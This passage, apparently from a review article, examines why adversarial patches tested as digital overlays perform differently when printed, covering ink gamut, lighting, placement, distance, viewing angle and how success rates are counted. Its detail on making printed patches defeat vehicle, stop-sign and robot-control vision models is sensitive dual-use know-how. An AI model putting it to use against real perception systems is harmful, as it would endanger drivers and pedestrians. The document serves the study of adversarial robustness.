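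*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports that printed patches made with the score failed to make a detector report a stop sign, because its confidence in that label stayed below the threshold of 0.5. The paper attributes the failure to the restricted range of colours and adds that the score does not adequately reflect how patches look in the real world. Testing the same file in software would help to separate these explanations, because restricted colours would already weaken the patch as a digital file, whereas a patch whose real-world appearance the score did not reflect would lose its effect only in print.

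Researchers usually combine the score with a second penalty, total variation:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}$$

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $v_{i,j}$ is the difference in value from the pixel below it, and $h_{i,j}$ is the difference from the pixel to its right. The sum is therefore small when neighbouring pixels are similar. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* includes this sum because cameras capture differences between adjacent pixels poorly.

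The total variation penalty suppresses speckle but does not favour a soft edge over a hard one, so Thys and colleagues are only partly right to describe it as favouring smooth colour transitions. In a row of eleven pixels that goes from black (0) to white (1), a single jump adds 1 to the sum, and so do ten steps of 0.1, even though a lens would blur the single jump more noticeably. A row that alternates between black and white adds 10.

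Total variation also takes no account of distance, as a file has the same value whether the camera is one metre or fifty metres from the print. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how many patch pixels fall within the width of one image pixel:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

If a patch is $R$ pixels and $s$ metres across, and each image pixel covers $g$ metres of the scene, then each image pixel spans $\rho = Rg/s$ patch pixels in each direction. Their decal was 256 pixels and 2 m across, and each image pixel covered 0.056 m, so $\rho$ was 7.17. A camera would therefore merge blocks of roughly seven by seven patch pixels into one, so the researchers blurred the decal to match while optimising it.

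### What one printer did to 216 colours

Shrestha and colleagues also measured their printer's gamut. They printed a chart of 216 colours from an evenly spaced RGB grid, scanned it, straightened the scan using markers at its four corners, and compared each colour with the one requested. The median CIEDE2000 difference was 14.4, and one colour in twenty differed by about 25 or more. Mean chroma fell by 46%, from 60.1 to 32.7, so an optimisation without this measurement would assume more saturated colours than the printer produces.

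The figures apply to one printer and one material. The scanner's lamp and sensor may also have contributed to the differences, and outdoor light and a drone's camera would change the patch further. But Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, saw a change in the same direction with a standard printer, ordinary paper and their test camera. In a photograph taken in daylight, the patch's colours were less saturated and its edges less sharp than in the file.

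Such errors weaken some patches more than others. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) imitated them in software by randomly changing each pixel by up to a set percentage of its value. With changes of up to 20%, the success rate of an ordinary patch fell from 89.4% to 83.3%, while that of a patch restricted to dark colours fell from 74.2% to 27.3%, perhaps because the dark patch depended on smaller differences between its colours.

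A real printer turns every area of the same requested colour into much the same wrong colour, whereas the simulated errors were random. A consistent shift preserves more of the pattern than random noise does, but the chart suggests it can be much larger than 20%. The simulated result is therefore better evidence that patches differ in their tolerance for colour errors than of how much effectiveness any patch would lose in print.

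### Restricting a patch to measured inks

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether limiting a patch to printable colours weakens it, as one might expect. Their patches were decals for the tops of vehicles, meant to stop models from finding the vehicles in pictures taken from almost directly above. This was an overlay test, in which software pasted the decals into rendered images of a simulated city.

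The researchers compared two kinds of decal that shared all 17 recorded optimisation settings and differed only in the available colours. One kind used evenly spaced RGB colours, and the other used colours measured from the chart, which the software reduced to eight. The median distance from a colour in the decal to the nearest colour the printer could produce was 8.0 for the first kind and 0.0 for the second. They optimised each kind three times with different random seeds and tested all six decals on 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used for the optimisation.

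The table shows average success rates. An attack succeeds if a model finds the vehicle in the clean image but not in the one with the decal. Closed-set segmentation models choose from a fixed list of classes, while the open-vocabulary model, CLIPSeg, segments whatever a text prompt describes. The last column shows whether all three decals of one kind scored higher than all three of the other.

| Model | Type | Evenly spaced colours | Measured inks | Difference | Clear separation? |
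|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Closed-set segmentation | 0.655 | 0.775 | +0.120 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 | Closed-set segmentation | 0.106 | 0.147 | +0.041 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | Closed-set segmentation | 0.012 | 0.017 | +0.005 | Yes |
| FCN-R50 | Closed-set segmentation | 0.187 | 0.213 | +0.025 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | Closed-set segmentation | 0.050 | 0.060 | +0.010 | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Closed-set segmentation | 0.037 | 0.035 | −0.003 | No |
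| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Open-vocabulary segmentation | 0.553 | 0.434 | −0.120 | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | Open-vocabulary segmentation | 0.536 | 0.414 | −0.122 | Yes |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 0.062 | 0.044 | −0.018 | Yes |
| FCOS | Detection | 0.066 | 0.056 | −0.010 | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 0.034 | 0.027 | −0.007 | Barely (by 0.0004) |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 0.054 | 0.051 | −0.002 | No |

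The measured inks raised the success rate on three of the six closed-set segmentation models and lowered it on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. The differences come from unrounded averages. The rates include cases in which any decal of that size would have fooled the model, but the researchers used the same unoptimised control for both kinds of decal, so this does not affect the differences between them.

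With three decals of each kind, all three of one kind will do better than all three of the other by chance one time in ten, so one such result among twelve comparisons would not be surprising. Chance is an unlikely explanation for DeepLabv3 and CLIPSeg, where the difference is at least eight times the typical variation between runs. The evidence is weaker for the two SegFormer models, where the difference is only a little over twice that variation. DeepLabv3 also found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean images, so its high success rates apply to an unusual subset. In the first run, the measured inks did better on all six closed-set models, so the effect would have looked uniform without the repeat runs.

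The comparison is also entirely digital, so each model received the decals in the colours of the file, including colours that this printer cannot produce. It shows that restricting the colours need not weaken an attack in software. The researchers' small physical test used only a decal with measured inks, so it remains unknown how much less effective the decals with evenly spaced colours would be in print.

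Shrestha and colleagues' first explanation was that printable colours are less saturated and push the optimisation towards coarser patterns, which survive better in a picture taken from high up. To test this, they made eleven more decals and ran them on SegFormer-B0. With eight inks at a mean chroma of 16.4, the success rate was 0.103. At 32.8, the measured level, it was 0.151, and at 47.7 and 58.6 it was 0.146 and 0.142. Very dull colours weakened the attack, but saturation above the measured level made practically no difference, since repeated runs with the same settings varied with a standard deviation of about 0.018.

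The number of inks did not explain the result either. With 3, 5, 8, 16 and 32 measured inks, the success rates were 0.110, 0.119, 0.151, 0.107 and 0.126. Similarly, when Schack and colleagues reduced the number of colours in a finished digital image, their patch remained as effective as the original.

Changing the hues had a larger effect. Shrestha and colleagues built three palettes of eight colours with the same lightness and nearly the same chroma as the measured inks, but with random hues. The success rates with these palettes were 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136. The particular colours therefore seem to matter more than their number or saturation, though Shrestha and colleagues leave open why. They call the measured inks a favourable set, but the best random palette came within one standard deviation of the inks' success rate. Three random palettes with one run each are too few to show whether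 the printer's colours are unusually good or whether many random palettes would do as well.

Replacing a generic colour list with a measured one can change a result in either direction. A printability score doesn't show which direction to expect, because it reduces a patch's colours to a single distance from the list.

In a separate comparison, the same study tested the combined effect of four constraints meant to make a decal realistic. They limited fine detail, penalised variation between neighbouring pixels, restricted the colours and kept the decal close to an ordinary cargo marking. With a 1.2 m decal against SegFormer-B0, success fell from 0.042 with freely chosen pixels to 0.001 with all four constraints, and the number of adjustable values fell from 196,608 to 378. This loss can't be attributed to the inks, because all four constraints were introduced together. The ink comparison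 applied all four to both kinds of decal, but used larger decals, 2 m across.

The fall to almost zero also began from a very low rate. In another pair, with 2 m decals seen from nearly overhead, the success rate fell from 0.555 without constraints to 0.223 with them. The constrained decal had twice as many optimisation steps and differed in other ways, so this pair is evidence that constraints lower success, but it can't show precisely by how much.

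### Photographs compared pixel by pixel

A scan records little more than the ink and the paper, while a photograph also includes the effects of room light and the camera. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, compared digital patches with photographs of the printed versions. They used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000, so cheap equipment does not explain the differences. Across three patches and three cameras (a stereo camera, a phone and a dashboard camera), an average of 99.34% of the pixels differed between the digital and the printed patch.

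This percentage is less informative than it looks, because it counts a pixel as different even if it changed by the smallest possible step. When the researchers photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory conditions, an average of 78.26% of the pixels differed from one photograph to the next. Most pixels would therefore have differed even if the print had been perfect.

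The largest change at any pixel averaged 221 brightness levels out of a possible 255 between the digital patch and the print, compared with 75 between consecutive photographs. The print therefore clearly differs from the digital patch by more than the camera's fluctuations. But the maximum can depend on a single pixel, and a slight misalignment at a sharp edge between black and white would be enough to make it very large.

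Biton and colleagues attribute the difference to the printing of colours, but their comparison can't separate the printer's effect from that of the light and the camera. The colour chart of Shrestha and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the ink. The repeated photographs show that a camera never captures a patch exactly the same way twice, so a single photograph is weak evidence that a printed patch works or fails. The same prints also lowered detectors' confidence much less than the digital patches did, and the researchers then optimised patches with a projector aimed at the real object.

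### Coloured lamps and digital filters

Researchers often include simple lighting changes when they optimise a patch. Thys and colleagues randomly change the patch's brightness and contrast and add noise, and Tan and colleagues do the same to the whole image. Schack and colleagues investigated how closely such digital adjustments match the effects of a real lamp.

They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant in a vase, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in a room where they could control the light. Most of their experiments used a patch meant to suppress detections by the YOLOv3 detector from anywhere in the scene. They tested it as a print in the room and as a digital overlay on a picture of the same scene. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds and identifies objects, so a low score means the patch works.

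Geometric changes had similar effects in both tests. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees sideways or up and down, but it lost its effect when the researchers turned it by more than about 20 degrees in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. Larger patches worked better in both tests. The digital patch was stronger throughout, but a tester could have predicted from the overlays which changes would weaken the printed patch.

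To test the effect of brightness, the researchers fixed the camera's exposure and raised the light in the room from 4 to 61 lux. The digital patch worked about equally well across the corresponding range. The printed patch also worked in dim light, but when the picture became so bright that it clipped, the detector did as well as it did without any patch. Automatic exposure would have avoided some of this clipping, but the researchers switched it off to imitate overexposure, which they describe as a common problem in applications such as autonomous driving.

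A second patch, which attacks the YOLOv5 detector and has to overlap its target, reacted differently to the same range of light. On the picture of the person, it worked better as the light increased, with the detector's confidence falling from 0.625 at 4 lux to 0.009 at 61 lux. On the tennis racket it worked worse, with confidence rising from 0.06 at 10 lux to 0.71 at 61 lux. The researchers suggest that the second patch may have suffered less from bright spots and clipping, but that would not explain the racket result, and they call for further tests. Testers therefore can't assume that more light always helps or always hurts a printed patch.

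The researchers tested hue with a colour-changing lamp. The printed patch failed when the lamp's hue was between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. Shifting the image's hue in software affected the patch only slightly, and at different hues, between 150 and 200 degrees.

Part of the reason is that a hue filter and a coloured lamp change colours differently. Suppose a red area reflects 0.8 of the red light and 0.1 each of the green and blue. A filter that rotates hues from red to blue turns it into an equally bright blue of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Under a blue lamp that emits 0.2 of red, 0.2 of green and 1.0 of blue, the same area gives 0.16, 0.02 and 0.10, which is nearly black. White paper turns blue under the lamp but stays white under the filter. The lamp can therefore completely change the contrasts between parts of a patch, while the filter preserves them.

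Schack and colleagues tried to close this gap by training a small neural network to find the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation that best imitated each lamp setting. The network used all four adjustments even when the researchers added only one coloured lamp, and the match was still poor. In one example, mAP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the best digital imitation, so the imitation made the patch look much more effective than it was.

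The network had only 28 images of one scene, 23 for training, and it could only adjust the picture as a whole. A method that treats each material and light source separately might do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the simple filters that many overlay tests rely on, but not against digital imitation in general.

Simulators can calculate light in more detail. In the rendered city of Shrestha and colleagues, a decal with measured inks succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 17.4% of cases in the morning, 11.8% at midday and 10.8% in the evening. Changing the viewing angle produced a larger spread. But the simulated weather was always clear, and the three times of day varied the light much less than a coloured lamp or an overexposed camera can, so the small spread is weak evidence that lighting would matter little for a printed decal.

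## Where the patch is placed and how the camera sees it

To place a patch digitally, the tester chooses pixel coordinates and a size, and software writes the patch's colours into the image there, normally upright and facing the camera. A printed patch has to go on a surface, which has its own position, tilt and edges and may be curved. The camera's viewpoint then determines the patch's position, size and shape in the image. These differences would remain even with perfect ink and constant light.

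### Pixel coordinates and real surfaces

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, note that most test protocols either fix the patch's position, for example at the centre or in a corner, or optimise it for only a handful of images. To measure how much position matters, they pasted ready-made patches at every second pixel position in 50,000 photographs, without rotating them.

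One of these patches covered 5% of the image, and its success rate against the classifier ResNet-50 varied with where it was placed. The rate was 0.32 at the best of four preset positions near the centre, 0.39 at random positions, and 0.46 when a segmentation model guided the patch onto the main object. It was 0.84 when an image counted as a success if at least one position worked.

The 0.84 figure is the least relevant to a physical attack, because the best position varies between photographs and may be in the middle of the sky. Trying thousands of positions also gives a patch many chances to succeed by luck. Counted the same way, a version covering only 0.2% of the image still reached 0.69. Kimhi and colleagues did not try a plain square at the same positions, so patches that cover the object may do better partly because they hide it.

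Some patches work only at the image position they were optimised for. *TAPDreamer* (2026) attacked a model that controls a simulated robot. With a patch optimised for any one of four image positions, the robot completed none of its tasks. But when the researchers moved the upper-left patch unchanged to the other three corners, the robot completed 93.5% to 95% of them, about as many as with a random pattern. This weakness could matter for a poster on a wall, which shifts across the picture whenever the camera turns, but an overlay test at one position would miss it. The moves were large, though, so the result doesn't show what a shift of a few pixels would do.

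*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also used simulated robots but moved the patch around the scene without changing its pattern or physical size. One robot-control model completed 76% of its tasks with the patch at the most harmful of three spots on the table, and 35% with the patch on an object. All five models did worse with the patch on the object, although some of the difference could be due to the patch hiding part of the object, as with the photographs.

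The patch placement that works best in software may not work best in print. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips placed around the car. The strips were more effective in software, but the roof patch held up better in print, which Woo and Lee attribute to its consistent visibility. The strips' narrowness may also have mattered. Each was 3.2 m long but only 20 cm wide, so if one image pixel covered 5.6 cm, a strip would be less than four pixels wide, compared with 25 in the digital version.

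### Tilt, bending, obstruction and blur

A flat patch looks narrower when the camera is off to one side, an effect called foreshortening. At an angle $\theta$ from straight on, its apparent width is $\cos\theta$ times its full width, which is 71% at 45 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and 34% at 70 degrees.

Perspective also makes the nearer edge look larger. If a poster 1 m square stands 5 m from the camera, turned 60 degrees away from it, the near edge is 4.57 m away and the far edge 5.43 m, so the near edge looks 19% taller. At 50 m, the difference is less than 2%. Rotating a square within the picture or resizing it evenly always gives another square, so an optimisation that includes only those changes never covers a view from the side.

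A curved surface distorts different parts of a patch by different amounts. If a patch wraps halfway round a lamp post, the middle third of the pattern takes up half of the visible width, and each outer third takes up a quarter. Cloth also creases, which can hide narrow bands of the pattern.

Software normally draws the patch on top of the finished image, so nothing covers it. On a street, a pedestrian or a parked van can hide part of a poster. Software also positions a patch to the exact pixel, while a person with tape may put it slightly too low or at an angle. Small errors may be harmless. The printed patch of Schack and colleagues failed only when it hung more than about 20 degrees crooked. Such errors matter more for a patch designed for one place, like the scene-specific billboards of Nesti and colleagues.

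Motion blur occurs when the camera or the patch moves while the shutter is open. A drone flying at 10 m per second moves 10 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If a pixel covers 5.6 cm of the ground, each point on the patch smears across almost two pixels.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages over random changes during optimisation, covers only some of these effects. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* lists rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise as the usual changes, along with several less common ones. Yuan and Zhang also included perspective and blur.

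| Effect in the scene | Usual EOT ranges | Less common additions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Included, as a change of size | Reduced camera resolution |
| Rotation within the picture | Included | – |
| Foreshortening and perspective | Often missing | Perspective transformations |
| Bending | Usually missing | Simulated creases and smooth warping |
| Partial occlusion | Usually missing | Cutting out parts of the patch |
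| Misalignment | Partly included, as random rotation or position | – |
| Motion blur | Usually missing | General blur |

Yuan and Zhang tested these components separately in reconstructed scenes. Patches optimised with only geometric changes did almost as well across viewing angles as patches optimised with all the components. Those optimised with only blur, noise and compression, or with only reduced camera quality, had success rates close to zero from most viewpoints.

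Simulated geometric changes may cover only a narrow range. In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) resized pictures of cars to between 50% and 100% and rotated them by at most 3 degrees to imitate a car's roll while driving. They listed no change of perspective. In their physical test, the car stood 7 m from the camera, so the result doesn't show how the patch would perform at other distances.

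### How distance removes detail

The size of an object in a photograph depends on its real size $L$, its distance $d$ and the camera's focal length $f$, measured in pixels:

$$L_{px} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

If a surface faces the camera from $d$ metres away and the focal length is $f$ pixels, one image pixel covers $g = d/f$ metres of the surface. Shrestha and colleagues tested their vehicle decals in a simulated city, using a camera with a focal length of 711 pixels. From 40 m overhead, each pixel covered 40/711, or 0.056 m.

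As calculated earlier, this gives their 2 m decal a ratio $\rho = Rg/s$ of about 7.2 patch pixels, or texels, per image pixel in each direction. If the decal were a chequerboard of single black and white texels, each seven-by-seven block that merges into one image pixel would contain 24 of one colour and 25 of the other. The camera would record an almost even grey, and the victim model would receive none of the pattern. Broad areas of colour survive because most image pixels fall entirely within one of them.

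Tilt makes the loss worse in one direction. At 60 degrees, each pixel covers twice as much of the surface along the tilted direction, so $\rho$ doubles there even if the distance stays the same. Software that halves the photograph's width and height before passing it to the model doubles $\rho$ in both directions. But a tester who pastes a patch into an image at its original size sets $\rho$ to 1, no matter how far away the poster is supposed to be.

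*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* examined patches made of small, evenly coloured regions, which should lose less detail when the image shrinks. The tests overlaid patches on images and measured a person detector's average precision, a detection score that is 100 here for clean images. Two of these patches reduced the score to 22.2 and 16.3, while an earlier patch design reduced it to 25.0 and random noise to 92.2.

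The researchers then displayed the patches on a screen attached to cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 m away. The new patches did better than the earlier design at most distances. All the optimised patches tended to lose their effect further away, but with large, unexplained spikes. The detector also became less confident about figures without a patch as the distance grew, so a low score at 9 m does not by itself show that a patch worked. The new patches were already stronger in software, which makes it hard to tell whether they also lost less of their effect with distance.

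In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches with a detector running on the onboard computer of a small test car. They put patches of three sizes at three places on a stop sign and recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds from each of five distances. They used plain white and black squares for comparison.

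At 0.30 m, the largest optimised patches covered about 14% of the image and lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, from 0.78 without a patch. The plain squares lowered it by 0.23 to 0.27, so most of the drop could have come from covering the sign. At 0.60 m, the black square caused a larger drop (0.15) than any optimised patch (0.04 to 0.11). At 0.90 m, where the largest patches would cover only about 1.6% of the image, the optimised patches lowered confidence by about 0.01.

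D'Urso and colleagues averaged their tabulated results over the three places on the sign, so the tables don't show how much placement mattered. The test used the real camera and computer, but the car and the sign stood still, so there was no motion blur.

### Height and angle in the decal study

Shrestha and colleagues placed their simulated camera at heights from about 20 to 60 m and at angles from directly overhead to 70 degrees off vertical. They had optimised the decal using only views within 8 degrees of vertical. The table shows the decal's success against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 at different heights, and includes only views from almost directly above. The texel ratio and the width are calculated with the formulas above.

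| Height | Texels per image pixel | Decal width in image pixels | Eligible views | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 3.4–5.4 | 75–47 | 68 | 0.691 |
| 30–40 m | 5.4–7.2 | 47–36 | 55 | 0.182 |
| 40–50 m | 7.2–9.0 | 36–28 | 60 | 0.067 |
| 50–63 m | 9.0–11.3 | 28–23 | 55 | 0.036 |

The decal covers the same share of the vehicle at every height, so a change in coverage can't explain the decline. Shrestha and colleagues point to the loss of fine detail, but that is probably only part of the explanation. They had blurred the decal during optimisation to suit a height of about 40 m, so the camera should still resolve most of its detail between 30 and 40 m. Yet success had already fallen by almost three quarters. The model may also respond differently to vehicles of different sizes.

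Success also fell as the camera moved away from the vertical. The second column of the next table gives the decal's area in the image at the middle of each range, relative to its area from directly above at the same height.

| Angle from vertical | Relative area of the decal | Eligible views | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 99% | 357 | 0.289 |
| 10–20° | 90% | 217 | 0.226 |
| 20–30° | 74% | 192 | 0.172 |
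| 30–40° | 55% | 394 | 0.074 |
| 40–50° | 35% | 328 | 0.040 |
| 50–60° | 19% | 228 | 0.009 |
| 60–70° | 8% | 80 | 0.000 |

The area shrinks faster than foreshortening alone would suggest because the camera also moves farther from the vehicle as the angle increases. The researchers varied the camera's height and angle without holding its distance constant, so at 60 degrees off vertical it is twice as far away as it would be directly overhead at the same height. The decline might be slower if the camera circled the vehicle at a constant distance.

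An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height or angle, so the decline is specific to the optimised pattern. Time of day made much less difference. But all these results come from only three vehicles, a box truck and two pickups. Against the four detectors in the study, the patch's success rate showed no clear trend with angle and stayed between 0.00 and 0.11, about the same range as with the unoptimised decal.

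### How the choice of views changes a success rate

A single success rate is an average over whichever views the tester chose. Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, note that most published rates come from fixed or limited viewpoints, and they propose writing the average out:

$$\text{average success} = \int w(\theta)\, r(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $r(\theta)$ is the success rate at angle $\theta$, and $w(\theta)$ is the weight of that angle in the test. The weights sum to 1. Two tests can give different averages because $r$ differs or because $w$ does.

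In the decal study, for example, a tester who used only views within 10 degrees of vertical would report a success rate of 0.289. The average over all eligible views is 0.127, less than half that rate, even though both results use the same digital decal and involve no printing.

Suppose somebody flies a drone over a printed decal, records the same mixture of views, and measures a success rate of 0.100. That is almost two thirds lower than the overlay result of 0.289, but overlays from the drone's viewpoints would have given only 0.127. The choice of views therefore accounts for 0.162 of the total fall of 0.189, leaving 0.027 for ink, light, blur and chance.

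A physical test can also use easier views than the synthetic one. Ji and colleagues studied patches that make detectors report a stop sign where there is none. Two existing methods, NDDA and MAGIC, produce such patches with an image generator, and AngleRoCL modifies both so that the patches work from more directions. The researchers simulated views up to 90 degrees to either side but photographed the prints only up to 70 degrees. The photographs therefore left out the most extreme angles, where a flat patch is barely visible.

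The third column below gives the highest average the simulated patches could have had over the narrower range, if every simulated success occurred within 70 degrees and all angles counted equally.

| Patches | Simulated, up to 90° | Simulated, highest possible up to 70° | Printed, up to 70° |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 23.8% | 30.6% | 28.4% |
| MAGIC | 26.3% | 33.8% | 22.7% |
| NDDA with AngleRoCL | 36.0% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
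| MAGIC with AngleRoCL | 32.5% | 41.8% | 65.9% |

The narrower range could explain why the ordinary NDDA patches appeared to do better in print, but it can't explain the whole increase for either set of AngleRoCL patches. The tests also differed in the patches and scenes they used. The researchers selected 25 patches per method for printing and photographed them on one road, while the simulations used larger sets of patches and six street scenes. The ordinary MAGIC patches did worse in print even though the photographs left out the hardest angles.

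## How attack success is counted

Two testers can photograph the same printed patch from the same positions and report different success rates if they exclude different photographs or define failure differently. When a paper scores its overlay test by one rule and its physical test by another, part of the gap between the results comes from the scoring.

### Which cases are eligible

Vision models make mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Suppose a detector misses an unpatched car in 20 of 100 views, and with a patch on the car it misses those 20 and 10 more. Counting every miss gives a raw success rate of 30%, but the patch caused only 10 of the misses. The patch can succeed only in the 80 views where the detector finds the unpatched car, so its success rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

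This matters most when the clean images are harder in one test than in the other. If the detector found every unpatched car in a dataset of clear photographs, an overlay test with 12.5% success would give the same figure by either method. If the 100 views above were photographs of a printed patch, a tester who compared raw rates would conclude that printing had more than doubled the patch's effect. Raw rates can also hide a fall in the patch's success. If the printed patch caused only 2 additional misses, its raw rate would still be 22%, although it would work in just 2.5% of eligible views.

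Shrestha and colleagues, who optimised vehicle decals with measured inks, count a view only if the model finds the vehicle in the clean image. A segmentation model must do so with an intersection over union (shared area divided by combined area) of at least 0.5. A detector's box must meet the same condition and have a confidence of at least 0.5. If no view qualifies, they report the success rate as undefined, not zero.

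The researchers needed this rule when they printed a decal and photographed it on die-cast model vehicles. In simulation, the segmentation model SegFormer-B0 had found the vehicle in 1,800 of 2,534 clean views, or 71%. In the clean photographs, it found the vehicle in only 5 of 24. They therefore gave no physical success rate for segmentation. Counting every failure as a successful attack would have produced a rate of about 79% even if the decal had done nothing.

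### What a blank patch would have done

Excluding ineligible views removes the mistakes that a model makes without a patch, but any object stuck to a car also hides part of it. To measure that effect, testers use a size-matched control, which is a blank, random or unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place. Subtracting its success rate gives the net success:

$$\text{net} = \text{ASR}_{\text{patch}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}$$

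Shrestha and colleagues used as their control the ordinary cargo marking that their decals had to resemble. Against the detector FCOS, the decal with measured inks had a raw success rate of 0.053 and the control had 0.049, which leaves a net success of 0.004. Across all four detectors and both kinds of decal, the control's rate was between 34% and 92% of the raw rate. The control can also account for much of a higher rate. With the prompt "a car", the segmentation model CLIPSeg lost the vehicle in 43.3% of eligible views with the optimised decal and in 32.6% with the plain marking.

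Net success also depends on the choice of control. Against SegFormer-B0, the optimised decal succeeded in 12.7% of eligible views, the cargo marking in 0.1% and a plain grey square in 8.2%. The decal's net success is therefore 12.6 percentage points when the cargo marking is the control and 4.5 when the grey square is. On a box truck with a large featureless body, the cargo marking even improved the overlap between SegFormer-B0's prediction and the true outline in 98% of views, apparently because any object on the roof was a sign of a vehicle.

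Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, paste patches onto people and count only the images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey square of the same size. All their tests use overlays, despite the word "Physical" in the title. Suppose the grey square causes 40 failures in 100 images, and the patch causes 70, including those 40. The raw success rate is 70%, and subtracting the grey square's failures gives a net success of 30 percentage points. But the patch causes failures in 30 of the 60 images where the model found the person behind the grey square, or 50%. Liang and colleagues prefer the 50% figure because subtraction can understate a patch's effect when the control itself causes many failures.

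Counting failures among eligible photographs can overstate a patch's success in physical tests, because no two photographs are identical. If a model fails at random in 10% of photographs, a harmless print will appear to defeat it in 10% of the eligible ones. The net success, which subtracts the failure rate with a control, would be about zero because random failures are equally common with the patch and the control.

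The physical test also needs its own control, even when the overlay test has one. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, attacked a detector that finds cars in aerial pictures. In overlays on pictures of a car park, their optimised roof patch lowered the detector's objectness score (its confidence that a box contains an object) by 88% on average, while a random pattern lowered it by 51%. They then filmed printed versions of the optimised patch on three cars there and compared them with footage without patches. The score fell by 79% on one car, 49% on another and 25% on the third. On two of the three cars, the printed patch lowered the score no more than a random pattern had in the overlays. Without a printed random pattern for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the physical effect came from the optimisation.

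In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), the printed patch succeeded 95.9% of the time on toy cars, while a control, a printed random patch of the same size and shape, succeeded 3.7% of the time. Covering part of the car therefore explains very little of the result. But low control rates are easier to obtain in targeted label-switch attacks, because hiding part of a car seldom makes a detector give it one particular wrong label.

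### Scores and thresholds

A pass-or-fail measure can turn a small difference between a digital patch and its print into a large difference in success rate. Suppose software discards any box with a confidence below 0.50. If the digital patch lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.45 in every image, its success rate is 100%. If the print lowers it to 0.55 in every image, its success rate is zero, although it retains 78% of the digital patch's effect on the confidence.

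Some successful attacks leave scores close to the threshold. In Shrestha and colleagues' illustrated examples of successful attacks on the detector RetinaNet, clean scores of 0.57 to 0.90 fell to between 0.42 and 0.49. With a threshold of 0.40, all of these attacks would have counted as failures.

Graded measures avoid the problem by recording how far the score falls. In its tests with cardboard figures, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* takes the highest detection score in each frame, averages these scores for each patch, and compares the results with those for a black screen and random noise. Du and colleagues report both the change in the average score and the share of frames with a detection at a range of thresholds. But a graded measure can make a harmless effect look important. A fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 may not change what a car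 does next, so readers need both kinds of result.

For detectors, the tester must also decide how accurate a box has to be. Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful when the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is below 0.5. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* proposes a much stricter standard, under which an attack fails if any predicted box overlaps the person at all. If the model draws a box around only a pedestrian's legs, the attack succeeds under the first rule and fails under the second.

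Liang and colleagues also show that the overlap threshold can change which model looks more vulnerable. They tested vision-language models, which respond to a written request with the coordinates of a box. When they raised the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, the attack success rate rose from 20.1% to 95.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 57.7% to 62.8% for InternVL3-2B. Qwen3-VL-2B always returned a box, but it was often too inaccurate for the higher threshold. In most of its failures, InternVL3-2B returned no box, which counts as a failure at any threshold.

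### One patch for one image or for many

A patch optimised for one image can be far more effective than a universal patch. Shrestha and colleagues measured the difference on 24 eligible views of two pickup trucks from almost directly overhead, with SegFormer-B0 as the victim model. They optimised a separate set of patches for each view and tested it on that same view, whereas the universal patches had to work on 855 training views. In the table, the "printable" patches met the four realism constraints described earlier, and the "free pixels" patches met none.

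| Patch | Vehicle pixels lost outside the patch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Universal, printable | 3.0% | 0.417 |
| Universal, free pixels | 6.5% | 0.583 |
| One per view, printable | 26.2% | 1.000 |
| One per view, free pixels | 47.0% | 1.000 |

With free pixels, the model lost 47.0% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch when the patch had to suit only one view, and 6.5% when it had to suit all of them. Printing played no part in this difference. A paper that compared single-image overlays with photographs of a universal print would therefore report a large gap even if the printer and camera were perfect.

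The universal patches appear to have done poorly mainly because each had to work on many views. Differences between the training and test vehicles are an unlikely explanation, because a universal patch with less optimisation removed only 3.3% of the pixels outside it even on its own training views, compared with 2.2% on new ones. Shrestha and colleagues treat the single-view results as an upper bound, not as a realistic attack.

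### How many cases a video contains

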